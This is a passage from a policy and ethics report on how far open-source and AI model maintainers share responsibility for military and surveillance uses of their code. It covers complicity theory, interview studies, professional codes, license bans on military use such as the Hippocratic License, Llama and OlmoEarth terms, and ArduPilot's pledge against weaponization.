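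Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what the person could have expected when acting, not by how things turned out. Chris Anderson could not have expected Spider's Web when he started ArduPilot in about 2007. But each new release is a separate act, and the developers who publish one today know much more than he did then.

### A library, an autopilot and a targeting feature

Suppose an army deliberately bombs civilians with drones. It trained the drones' detector with PyTorch, flies them with ArduPilot, and uses an open-source program that picks a person out of the video and steers the drone into them. The wrong is equally grave for all three projects, so any differences in their maintainers' responsibility come from the other factors.

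| Factor | General library | Autopilot | Targeting feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Maintainers know that armies use it, but rarely which | Press reports may identify the user | The author knows it is for attacks, though not always whose |
| Centrality | Low, as other libraries would do | Moderate, as a few good alternatives exist | High if few others offer it |
| Choices still to come before the harm | Many | Several | Few |
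| Shared purpose | None | None | The author wants attacks to succeed, though perhaps only lawful ones |

PyTorch's maintainers bear almost no responsibility for the bombing. Even if they knew of this army's crimes and released the next version anyway, their share would still be tiny, because PyTorch is no more adapted to bombing than to sorting fruit.

ArduPilot's maintainers are in a harder position. Drones need an autopilot to reach their targets, and the maintainers may know who is flying the drones. On Lepora and Goodin's account, continuing to publish makes the maintainers slightly complicit, so they need a justification, and the benefit to civilian users may well provide one. If they help the army's engineers tune the drones, their contribution becomes more central and closer to the harm, and no benefit to civilian users justifies it.

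The developer who wrote the targeting feature can't defend it by citing civilian uses. Even a developer who meant it only for lawful defense could have foreseen that anyone, including this army, could download it. Similarly, in surveillance, a developer would struggle to present a program that sorts faces by ethnicity as general-purpose code. But a feature's label doesn't settle the matter. Following a moving person is useful for filming a cyclist, so a maintainer has to ask what the feature does beyond what that filming requires.

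### How deepfake developers explained their responsibility

Developers tend to disclaim responsibility in a few familiar ways, which *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) records in unusual detail. The paper studies a volunteer project whose software puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Most such videos online are pornography made without the consent of the women shown. The project had published a statement against that use, and the researchers chose it partly because its leaders were willing to talk about ethics.

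The researchers interviewed eleven people who developed, tested, moderated or used the software. Most interviews were video calls of about an hour, and two were text chats. All the participants were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and also observed the project's chat rooms and its work on GitHub.

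Contributors repeatedly cited the license as the reason nothing could be done. "We've got very limited control," one leader said, explaining that open-source software comes with no restrictions on its use. This leader had helped choose the license but did not describe it as a choice. Another contributor thought that the GPL ruled out any later change because there is "no takesies-backsies". Widder and colleagues conclude that developers treated the freedom to run a program for any purpose as an unquestioned norm. Developers also extended this freedom beyond its legal meaning. Some opposed a built-in filter against pornography because users could remove it, although the GPL does not prevent a project from including one.

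Some participants also said that the technology could not be taken back and that others would develop it anyway, and some compared themselves to makers of paint. One leader learned from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography. The reports helped to fix bugs, so the leader tried not to read those details.

Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leading figure in the ethical source movement, presents these as arguments developers made to deny responsibility, and asks whether they are "comforting fictions". That is too harsh on this group, because the same leaders refused technical help to people making pornographic deepfakes and banned some who asked for it. The study covers eleven people in one project, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. Makers of a tool known for abuse may also have rehearsed their answers more than an ArduPilot developer would have.

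Its most useful idea for military software is to distinguish harm caused by faults in the code from harm caused by software that works exactly as its authors intended. Open development is good at finding and fixing faults, such as a detector that misses dark-skinned pedestrians, but no bug fix will help the victims of software that works as intended.

Professional engineers show a similar pattern. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes interviews by Widder and Nafus in which people working on AI systems took responsibility only for the parts under their direct control. In *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study of accountability for AI in general, a machine-learning engineer described how a developer could instead shift responsibility to a component's makers by saying, "I am just using someone else's component." If a library's maintainers and users blame each other, the victim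 has nobody to complain to.

### "Someone else would have written it"

This is often true. One leader of the deepfake project thought it had probably played a part in an attempt to influence an election, but said the people responsible would otherwise have found another app. An army that lost ArduPilot would probably turn to PX4. Brock observes that AI tools now turn plain-language requests into code, which makes a missing program easier to replace than it was a few years ago, although years of flight testing are harder to replace.

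Lepora and Goodin discuss a firing squad in which four bullets strike the victim's heart at once. No single marksman made a difference, since the other three bullets would have killed the victim anyway. But each would have made a difference if the other guns had jammed, so Lepora and Goodin count each shot as a real contribution. By the same reasoning, ArduPilot's centrality in the arms maker's case above stays at 0.6 even if the company could switch to PX4 the same day.

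Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people who knowingly participate in a collective harm are to blame whether or not they causally contribute to it. This fits a programmer who joins a weapons team. Publishing a library for everyone is less clearly a form of participation, so Lawson's principle is a weaker basis for blaming an autopilot's maintainers than for blaming someone who writes a targeting feature.

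Replaceability matters more when choosing how to respond. If another program would replace the code within a week, withdrawing it will protect few people, and a maintainer who does so anyway is mostly avoiding personal involvement. That may be worth doing, but not if it harms other users too much. Replaceability does not excuse private help, because a maintainer loses nothing of value by refusing to consult for an arms maker.

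### "A tool is neutral"

The analogies to a paint maker, a knife and a hammer all assume that a person chooses how to use a tool. Trusilo and Danks answer that AI differs from earlier tools because it improves so many other technologies at once. An aircraft engine can carry a missile, but it can't design one or choose its target. The difference is real, but electricity and computers also improved many technologies at once, and nobody blames power engineers for every electric weapon.

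A simpler reply is that some tools are more neutral than others. Widder and colleagues cite the philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that a design encourages some uses and makes others harder. One of their participants made a similar point, saying that built-in restrictions would stop many would-be makers of pornography, who want quick results and don't care how the software works. PyTorch is close to neutral, while a bomb-release routine is suited to one use. An autopilot is much nearer to PyTorch than to the routine. The neutrality argument is therefore a good defense of general software, but a weaker defense of a feature the more its design suits a weapon.

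Researchers make a similar defense when they call their work "basic research". In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder (2024) examines US Defense Department calls for AI research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and argues that the label shelters academics from moral questions while their work still serves a military agenda. Calling software "general-purpose" can shelter its maintainers in the same way. If they accept a series of changes that only one army wants, they should stop calling the software general-purpose, even if each change looked harmless.

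### "Withdrawing harms civilian users"

Most people who rely on an autopilot have nothing to do with war. Brock mentions drones that carry blood between London hospitals, and says that transport, retail and utilities all depend on open-source software. If maintainers deleted a widely used project, those users would lose its security fixes, while an army with its own copy and engineers might hardly notice.

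Lepora and Goodin's account allows for this argument, since their book is about people who help wrongdoers in order to help victims. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* takes Oskar Schindler as the model case. He consorted with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. They write that being complicit "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". But they insist on calling it complicity, because people who admit that their conduct needs justifying will keep checking whether the justification still holds.

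Civilian benefit is a reason to continue publishing ArduPilot or a general face-detection library, but not to take a private call with an arms maker, accept a patch for releasing grenades or add a race classifier. Hospitals lose nothing if a maintainer refuses those requests.

### "The use may be just"

Ukraine's defense is the clearest modern case in which military use of this software looks right. In March 2022, 141 countries voted at the United Nations to deplore Russia's invasion of its neighbor as aggression, and the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense against armed attack. Spider's Web struck military aircraft on military airfields. Brock also mentioned a Russian missile that badly injured a 29-year-old open-source contributor and killed the contributor's wife. To someone in that position, a developer's refusal to have anything to do with weapons may look like a choice open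 only to people who are safe.

If the attack was justified, ArduPilot's developers did not contribute to a wrong. Some would say they should have done more to help. A developer who believes that Ukraine is defending itself lawfully, and that better drones would save its citizens, has a moral reason to help, subject to export rules. A blanket pledge against weapons overrides that reason.

One objection to acting on this view is that a country with a just cause can still commit war crimes, so a maintainer who helps should consider how a unit fights as well as whom it fights for. Another is that the software reaches both sides. Ukraine and Russia both fly attack drones with Betaflight, and its maintainers cannot take credit for Ukraine's use while disclaiming Russia's, because they did the same thing for both. Maintainers can favor the defender only by helping selectively, which requires a project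 to decide which wars are just. Repeated votes on that question would probably break up a project with contributors in Moscow, Kyiv, Tel Aviv and Tehran.

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) object to weapons more generally, describing the killing of any human being as "a profound, unrepairable harm". They describe AI researchers as "implicated subjects", the scholar Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from an oppressive system without controlling it, and urge colleagues to refuse military funding and collaboration. They say the term is not meant to assign guilt, which makes it easier to accept than an accusation of complicity. But it covers nearly everyone in the field, so it is less useful to a maintainer judging a specific patch. The paper also does not discuss what a country under invasion should use to defend itself.

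A pledge against all weapons can still be a sensible policy for a project whose members think some wars are just. It is predictable, it doesn't require the project to investigate every conflict, and it leaves members free to help Ukraine in their own time. Its defenders should admit that it sometimes means withholding help from people who deserve it.

### Developers' views on military work

Surveys suggest that developers distinguish between kinds of military work much as the complicity account does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military applications such as logistics. They also had little trust in national militaries.

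Industry staff were more relaxed about military funding itself. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States in work published in 2020. It found that 38 percent were positive about projects funded by the Defense Department and nearly 40 percent were neutral. The two results are compatible because CSET asked about any AI project with military funding, while the other survey asked about specific applications.

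Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed many minds, and neither targeted open-source maintainers. More recent writing is mostly testimony and argument. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of early-career AI researchers describe learning how computer vision contributes to military and surveillance systems, and worrying that improving AI "would require complicity". Some senior colleagues warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their field. Accounts like theirs show that some researchers have this worry and that career pressure can discourage people from voicing it, but not how many share it.

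### What professional codes ask

Many maintainers' employers and universities recognize the codes of ethics of two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for computer scientists and IEEE for engineers. The ACM rewrote its code in 2018 and IEEE revised its own in 2020, but neither code prohibits work on weapons.

The ACM code is more specific about harm that has already occurred. When harm is unintended, those responsible must undo or mitigate it as far as possible. When a system is meant to cause harm, they must make sure the harm is ethically justified and keep it to a minimum. Members must also report signs of risk, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. Leaders must also take special care of systems that society has come to depend on, a duty that fits the stewards of a project like PyTorch.

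IEEE members promise to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment. The IEEE code emphasizes warning people and has no equivalent of the ACM code's duty to undo harm. If a maintainer learns that secret police use their face-recognition library to find dissidents, the obvious step under the IEEE code is to disclose the danger. Under the ACM code, the maintainer would also have reason to reduce it, perhaps by refusing to support the agency or removing a feature that only such agencies use.

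Under the ACM code, "those responsible" for harm have a duty to repair it, but Brock and the ethical source movement disagree about whether an upstream maintainer is responsible. The codes also bind only members, so a volunteer who belongs to neither society hasn't agreed to follow them. They are most useful as a check on maintainers who describe themselves as professionals, since such people can't easily say that known harm is no concern of theirs.

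### Duties that most positions share, and those they dispute

People who otherwise disagree mostly accept that a maintainer should not knowingly assist a wrongful use. The neutrality Brock defends applies to licenses and does not oblige anyone to give private help. The deepfake project's leaders were strongly committed to unrestricted use, but they refused to help users they thought were doing wrong.

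The view that maintainers should be candid about known uses is almost as widely shared. Gerkey stressed that Open Robotics had never hidden its military sponsors or its work for them, and several of his critics said his openness had reassured them. A maintainer who knows of a military user should not tell contributors that the project is purely civilian. Publishing the details of a Ukrainian unit's drones could get its members killed, but a maintainer can acknowledge the use without giving the details.

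Most positions also support making a public decision and giving reasons for it. This lets contributors, who work for free, choose whether to stay. Some would leave if they knew that the project welcomed arms makers, and others would leave if it turned arms makers away. A public decision also commits the maintainers to an answer before a company or an angry crowd presses for one.

The remaining disagreements are about how far responsibility extends:

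- Brock would not count continued publication as assistance to a known wrongdoer. Lepora and Goodin's account does count it, though as a small contribution that civilian benefits can justify.
- Gerkey screened the projects that Open Robotics joined and did not try to police its users. The ethical source movement wants developers to use whatever influence they have over users as well.
- Trusilo and Danks expect developers to look for likely conflict uses before release. A neutral maintainer can wait until someone brings evidence, and may not act even then.
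- Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia would refuse all military collaboration. A maintainer who thinks Ukraine's cause is just may see that refusal as the wrong.

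## Deciding whether the license should forbid military or surveillance use

Maintainers who want to keep their work out of weapons often think of the license first, because it applies to everyone who copies the code. A code of conduct binds contributors, and refusing to give private help affects only people who ask for it. A use restriction in the license can make some military or police use unlawful, but whether it changes what anyone does depends on who the user is and whether somebody can sue them.

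### How a ban binds a user

A license that bans certain uses lets people copy, change and distribute a program on condition that they avoid those uses. A user who breaks the condition loses the permission, and any further copying is infringement. Most such licenses also require every copy to carry the same terms, so the ban applies to later users too.

American courts enforce license conditions if the wording is clear. The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which Berquist (2008) describes in *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses*. Jacobsen had published free software for controlling model trains. Katzer copied some of the files without describing the changes or including the license information, and a trial court treated this as only a breach of contract. The appeals court disagreed because the license allowed copying "provided that" users did those things. This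 wording made the requirements conditions, which copyright law enforces, while other promises in a license are covenants, which only contract law enforces. Contract law usually offers compensation for lost money, and the author of a free program may not have lost any.

Jacobsen's conditions concerned copying and distribution, but a ban on weapons concerns what people do with the program afterwards. In 2010 another appeals court, in a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, held that breaking a license rule is infringement only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. An army that installs an autopilot on a thousand drones makes a thousand copies, so breaking a weapons ban this way should count as infringement. Infringement is harder to show when a soldier runs a copy that the army already owns, since US law lets the owner of a copy run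 it.

Many lawyers question whether copyright protects an AI model's weights, because a computer calculates them during training. If copyright doesn't apply, the model's license is only a contract, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to it.

Normally only the copyright owner can sue to enforce the license. The owner must discover the use, show that the code is theirs and pay for a case in a court with jurisdiction over the user. People injured by a drone have no claim under an ordinary license, even if the drone's operator clearly broke the terms.

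Armies are especially hard to sue. A foreign state can often claim immunity. The US government allows copyright suits, but the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* limits the owner to a claim for money in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule protects contractors who act for the government with its authorization or consent. According to *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, that consent is usually implicit in a contracting officer's direction. An American maintainer therefore can't get a court order to stop the Pentagon or its authorized contractors from using a program.

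A maintainer who sues over a license violation may recover little money. The US Navy copied a 3D-graphics program from the German company Bitmanagement onto hundreds of thousands of computers without the usage-tracking software that the courts treated as a condition of the license. In 2022 the Court of Federal Claims awarded the company about $154,000. Bitmanagement sold its program, so the court could base the award on a price. For a free program, the award might be close to the legal minimum of $750 per work.

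### Changing an existing project's license

A GPL project such as ArduPilot would need its contributors' consent to add a ban. Some companies avoid this problem by having contributors first sign an agreement that lets the company change the license.

Projects under permissive licenses such as MIT or Apache 2.0 can add a ban to their next version faster, because the maintainers don't need to ask every contributor. These licenses let anyone who keeps the original notices put the code into a product with stricter terms. But the ban would reliably cover only the code the maintainers own, and an arms maker could still take everyone else's code from an earlier release. Contributors who dislike the change could also fork that release.

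A maintainer who adds a ban on military use to the GPL or AGPL can't be sure that users must keep it. The database company Neo4j added a restriction on commercial use to the AGPL, a version of the GPL written for online services. The AGPL lets recipients remove "further restrictions" from the terms, but a trial court held that they can remove only restrictions added by a licensee, not those added by the original licensor. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* reported that the defendant had dropped the issue, leaving someone else to challenge the ruling. In a later appeal, the Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) defended the right to remove such terms.

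The Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* reports that, in the same dispute, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that it was false advertising to call software under Neo4j's restricted terms "open source". A project that adopts a ban should change its license file and also stop describing itself as open source on its website and in its package descriptions.

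### Attempts since 2002

Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, published his software under the JSON license, which is the MIT license with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He defined neither word. Crockford later said that IBM's lawyers had asked for an exemption because they couldn't vouch for their customers, and that he gave IBM and its "minions" permission to do evil.

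The JSON license's joke clause, which required that the software be used "for Good, not Evil", made work for other developers, and nobody has identified a harmful use that it prevented. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, treated the license as non-free, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation stopped its projects from including code under it. Developers wrote replacements, and the main JSON library for Java moved to the public domain in 2022.

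Coraline Ada Ehmke released the first version of the Hippocratic License in September 2019. It barred uses that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of underprivileged people. In LeadDev's *From open source to ethical source* (2020), she says criticism led her to replace this wording with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Version 2.1, from March 2020, sent disputes to arbitration under the Hague Rules, a set of procedures for human rights claims against businesses. Ehmke told Hunter (2020), in *Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?*, that corporations have "every advantage" in court.

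The current version of the Hippocratic License, 3.0, dates from October 2021. The text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0* has no arbitration clause. People harmed by a user or its suppliers may sue the user directly. After notice of a violation, a user has 30 days to correct it or lose the license. The drafters also listed which sections are conditions, as *Jacobsen* made advisable.

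The standard text forbids killing "without lawful cause", so an army fighting lawfully may use the software. A project that wants a wider ban has to select optional modules, and their wording deserves a close look:

- The military module excludes any entity that "conducts military activities", along with its agents and affiliates. It applies to who the user is, so it bars an army hospital from using the software to schedule operations. An independent factory that makes bombs could argue that manufacturing is not a military activity.
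- The mass-surveillance module covers government agencies and multinational corporations that take part in such programs. A small domestic company is covered only if it represents one of them.
- The law-enforcement module excludes anyone who sells goods or services to a police agency, which would include a caterer, but doesn't mention the police themselves.

A maintainer who wants to stop weaponization or the tracking of dissidents would do better to name those purposes in the license. Civil Software Licenses, a proposal for variants of the MIT and Apache licenses, has the same weakness as the military module because its clause targets military organizations. The proposal also requires derivative works to carry the clause.

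**Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL)** attach a list of forbidden uses to a model, its code or an application. They became prominent in 2022, when the BigScience research project used one for its language model BLOOM. Many don't ban military use. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compares 77 clauses from seven such licenses, and almost all the licenses have clauses against discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

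An online generator lets developers build their own behavioral-use license from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examines the 308 licenses that people made with it in its first 14 months. Users chose clauses on warfare and on injury or death less often than most others. The researchers suggest that people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm, and they expect these clauses to become more common as robotics grows. Nearly half the licenses covered source code, although older licenses of this type mostly covered models.

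**The ImpACT licenses.** Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute in Seattle, wrote some of the most specific terms. Its license for high-risk models and data forbids use for "military weapons purposes" and for military surveillance, including research on it (Ai2, 2024). It also forbids police from using live biometric scanning to identify people in public places. Ai2 could end the license of a user who did not correct a breach within 30 days, require them to delete their copies, and publicly name them as a violator. New versions of the terms did not apply to copies people had already downloaded.

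Ai2 set three levels of risk. Users could share low-risk material if they put the restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the next recipient, but had to keep high-risk material to themselves. Ai2 planned to introduce the licenses with OLMo, its family of open language models, but released OLMo in February 2024 under Apache 2.0, which has no such ban. In its May 2024 newsletter, Ai2 moved Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, to a license that asks only for attribution, and told researchers that this would make their work "significantly easier". Ai2 had lawyers and ethicists on staff and could name violators publicly, yet it gave up the restrictions on its main releases within months.

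### Llama, DeepSeek and recent vision models

Meta has banned military use of its Llama language models since it released Llama 2 in July 2023. The license requires users to follow a policy against activities that risk death or bodily harm, including "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage."

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military question-answering model, ChatBIT, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Their paper described uses in intelligence work and operational decisions, but it was about a prototype and doesn't show that any unit used it. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized and broke its policy. Meta is not known to have taken legal action.

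Three days later, Meta announced that US agencies working on defense and national security could use Llama, as could contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It later extended the permission to allied governments. The ban remained in the policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, but in practice it now applies only to armies that Meta has not approved. Meta could make these exceptions by announcement because it owns the models, whereas a volunteer project with hundreds of copyright owners would have to ask all of them.

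Meta has moved its vision models from open licenses to restricted ones. It released SAM 2, a 2024 model that outlines objects in images and video, under Apache 2.0. The 2025 licenses for SAM 3 and DINOv3, a general image model, forbid activities covered by the US arms regulations. They also forbid end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". It is unclear whether that phrase bans all military use or only the kinds that trade law already prohibits.

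The Chinese company DeepSeek moved the other way, from forbidding military use to allowing it. Its license for the V2 and V3 language models ruled out "military use in any way", but it released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT license in January 2025 and a V3 update under the same license in March. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. If the vehicle runs R1, the MIT license permits that use. Even under the earlier ban, DeepSeek was unlikely to sue a state-owned arms company.

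Ai2 has since returned to restrictions for one family of models. *OlmoEarth* (2025) introduces models that interpret satellite images, for example to map crops, assess fire risk or detect ships. Ship detection helps fisheries officers but could also help a navy. Ai2 released the models under a custom OlmoEarth Artifact License. According to Guerrero, an executive at the software company Voxel51, the license bars military and extractive-industry use. He also calls OlmoEarth open source, although a model with such a ban does not qualify as open source.

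| Models | Terms on military use |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 (2023–2025) | Banned, with exceptions since November 2024 for the US and some allies |
| SAM 2 (2024) | Allowed |
| DINOv3 and SAM 3 (2025) | Restricted, in unclear wording |
| DeepSeek V2 and the first V3 (2024) | Banned |
| DeepSeek R1 and later V3 releases (2025) | Allowed |
| OLMo (2024 onward) | Allowed |
| OlmoEarth (2025 onward) | Reported as banned |

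These changes seem to reflect each publisher's commercial and political interests more than any agreed view of military AI. Publishers of language models compete for developers, who prefer familiar license terms. A model that analyzes satellite images has a more obvious military use and a smaller market, so its publisher loses less by imposing a ban.

### Arguments for and against a ban

A license that forbids military or surveillance use doesn't meet the Open Source Definition, because clause 6 rules out bans on fields of endeavor. Besides losing the "open source" label, software under such a license is kept out of the main collections of Linux distributions, and many companies automatically accept only licenses that the Open Source Initiative has approved. Bruce Perens recalls in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work* that Debian put Berkeley's circuit simulator, whose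 license banned use by the South African police, in its "non-free" archive.

Perens's legal objections were that the first Hippocratic License was too vague for a court, that many of the worst offenders are states beyond the reach of copyright law, and that a license is a poor substitute for criminal law. He offered to help Ehmke lobby for better laws. Perens, whose father fought the Nazis, also had a moral objection. Every war leaves its losers worse off, so as he read the license, it would have barred even an army fighting the Nazis from using the software.

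Ehmke answered some of this criticism by adopting the Universal Declaration, and told Hunter that she was concerned with extremes, not gray areas. This approach works well for torture and slavery but is less helpful for weapons, because the Declaration doesn't forbid lawful war. A maintainer who wants to exclude all armies has to add the military module, which brings back Perens's objection about just wars because it treats Ukraine's army and Russia's alike.

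The GPL forbids adding restrictions, so nobody may distribute a program that combines GPL code with code whose license bans military use. Two ethical licenses can also conflict if each requires the combined program to carry only that license's terms. Use restrictions may weaken the export-control exemption for published code.

Supporters reply that a license has value even if it is never tested in court. The Organization for Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL3)* describes the license as a way for a community to set standards that users must accept. In the FAQ to *The Hippocratic License*, the organization compares licenses to computer security, where several obstacles together deter attackers although none is certain to work. A clear ban also means maintainers don't have to explain their position each time an arms maker contacts them.

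The best practical argument for a ban is that companies with lawyers obey licenses. Hunter quotes Kevin Fleming of the financial data company Bloomberg, who said that banks would never use software that came with a human rights guarantee because "legally, they can't take that risk". Ehmke answered that she didn't want her software in a bank that was scared to make the promise. Fleming's remark is good evidence that such terms deter banks, which are cautious. But an arms maker working for its own government has less to fear, especially in the United States, where the government's consent protects it from being sued by the copyright owner. Of the companies a ban would target, a commercial drone company that sells to both farmers and armies is the most likely to take notice.

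### Evidence of effect

No court is known to have enforced a ban on military or surveillance use in a public software license. Some companies may still have complied, since a company that reads the terms and chooses another library leaves no record. Meta's exception for American defense contractors suggests that at least some of them wanted permission, though ChatBIT suggests that researchers in a rival army were willing to go without it.

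Many AI models have licenses that restrict their use. McDuff and colleagues counted 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Licenses with use restrictions covered 12.1 percent, and open-source licenses covered 61.5 percent. An earlier count found that the restricted share rose from almost nothing to more than 20 percent in the 18 months from mid-2022, so it may have fallen since, if the two counts are comparable. Much of the restricted total comes from a few companies' models and the versions that others derive from them.

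Developers support such restrictions more than they use them. In a February 2020 Twitter poll that Hunter describes, 51 percent of more than 1,200 respondents favored adding a human rights clause to the MIT license. The respondents chose to answer a poll by Tobie Langel, a supporter of the ethical source movement, so the result is weak evidence about developers in general.

The most direct evidence concerns what happens to a model's license terms as people build on it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected license data for 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They chose 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", searched GitHub for Python files that named them, and analyzed the code to check that each program loaded the model. This left 136,375 projects, whose license files they scanned and compared with the models' terms.

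Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5 percent) were flagged as license conflicts. In 84.9 percent of the conflicts, a project under permissive terms used a model with a special machine-learning license. Only 0.4 percent of links from models with these licenses led to projects that kept a license of that type, compared with 25.3 percent for copyleft licenses.

A flagged conflict is not always a breach. Many programs download the model from Hugging Face when they run and never distribute it, and it is debatable whether their developers must repeat its terms. The researchers also relied on license labels, which are sometimes wrong. They did not examine what the projects were for, so the study doesn't measure military use. It does show that someone who finds a model through a GitHub project will rarely learn about a ban from that project's license.

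Ordinary compliance software may not warn them either. When Jewitt and colleagues ran the same links through the European Union's table of license compatibility, it flagged only 3.2 percent, because it was designed for conventional software. This weakens the argument that lawyers will notice a ban, since they have to know that the model is there and read its terms.

Developers often fail to meet even simple license terms. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited models and applications under permissive licenses, which require little more than keeping the license text and copyright notice. Of the applications using models that supplied both, only 5.75 percent kept the notice. Developers probably drop the notice out of carelessness, and a ban on weapons gets lost in the same way.

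McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for checking whether users obey license clauses that restrict use are "severely lacking". A code scanner can find a restricted library in a product, but it can't tell whether the product inspects bridges or aims missiles. The researchers suggest public channels for reporting violations, and hidden marks in models or their output that would help trace the source of either.

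### One restricted library in a large framework

Suppose one developer owns a small library that tracks objects across video frames. Versions 1 to 4 use the MIT license. After learning that an arms maker uses the library, the developer releases version 5 under Hippocratic License 3.0 with the military module. A robotics framework under a permissive BSD license depends on the library and automatically installs the newest version. Of the 400 other packages that depend on the framework, 300 have permissive licenses, 60 use the GPL and 40 are closed commercial products.

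The night version 5 appears, every automatic build downloads it. All the programs still run, so most maintainers notice nothing.

The framework's own code probably stays under the BSD license if it only calls the library. If its maintainers have copied tracking code from version 5 into the framework, the result is a derivative work, and they must distribute it under the new license. Anyone who ships the framework and the library together must include the Hippocratic License. Under that license, everyone who uses the library is a licensee, even if they have never seen the terms.

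The 60 GPL packages have the clearest problem, because the GPL forbids the restriction that the Hippocratic License requires. If their code and the library form one program, their maintainers can't distribute it. Users may still combine the two privately. Debian's main collection can't include software that needs a non-free package, so the framework would have to drop the library to stay there.

Several of the 40 companies have license scanners, and their lawyers ask about version 5. One makes robots that carry meals around hospitals, but its parent company runs training exercises for a navy. Version 5 bars affiliates of entities that conduct military activities, so the robot maker may not use it, even in its hospital robots.

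| User | Effect of version 5 |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist who installs the framework | Bound by the new terms, probably without knowing it |
| Maintainer of a GPL package | Can't distribute a program combined with version 5 |
| Hospital robot maker with a naval parent | Barred |
| Arms maker that kept version 4 | Not bound, but gets no further fixes |
| Pentagon contractor authorized to use version 5 | In breach, but the developer can only claim money from the government |
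| Foreign army that uses version 5 | In breach, though a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed |

Within days someone reports the problem, and the maintainers set the framework to install version 4. They now need a fork to fix faults in that version. The arms maker can use the fork too, so it still gets fixes. The developer has publicly objected and stopped contributing improvements to the arms maker, but has lost most civilian users.

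The developer could have limited the damage by leaving the tracker under the MIT license and restricting only a separate, optional model trained to recognize people. Packages that only need the tracker would carry no ban, and the restriction would cover the part most useful for surveillance. Forbidding weapons and the covert tracking of people, rather than excluding military organizations, would also have spared the hospital robots. The arms maker could still train its own recognition model, but it would have to collect the pictures itself.

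## Setting rules for contributions and user support

Maintainers can refuse to help a weapons project without changing their license, by deciding which changes to merge and whose questions to answer. The developers of the drone autopilot ArduPilot have promised since 2018 not to knowingly support weaponization. By contrast, the Dronecode Foundation, which hosts the rival autopilot PX4, opened a working group in 2026 on a military extension of MAVLink, a protocol both autopilots use.

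ArduPilot belonged to Dronecode until 2016, when they split in a dispute over ArduPilot's GPL license. Ramón Roche, who runs Dronecode, notes in *Community Update* that the foundation now publishes under the permissive BSD and Apache 2.0 licenses.

### ArduPilot's code of conduct

Both communities adapted their codes of conduct from the same template, the Contributor Covenant, which deals with harassment and courtesy. Dronecode's version, posted on the PX4 forum as *PX4 Community Code of Conduct*, has no clause on weapons. ArduPilot's developers added rules on weapons and on aircraft that carry people. Two of the additions do most of the work:

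- Members pledge to "Not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot".
- Unacceptable behavior includes intentionally changing the code to support weaponization, and "Knowingly designing, testing or using weaponized systems running ArduPilot".

"Facilitate" is broad enough that it could cover introducing an arms maker to a consultant, as well as writing code for the company. "Using" is broad too. A developer whose country conscripts them to fly armed drones with ArduPilot breaks the rule even if they are defending their own town, because the rule has no exception for self-defense.

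The words "knowingly" and "intentionally" narrow the rule, so a developer who improves the autopilot's navigation doesn't break it if an army later benefits. But members also promise to try to understand the intent of work that might lead to a weapon, so they can't excuse themselves by not asking.

Anyone who joins the development team accepts the code of conduct. Most of it applies only in project spaces and when someone represents the project in public. The rules on weapons and crewed aircraft apply all the time, which matters because many developers also work as drone consultants.

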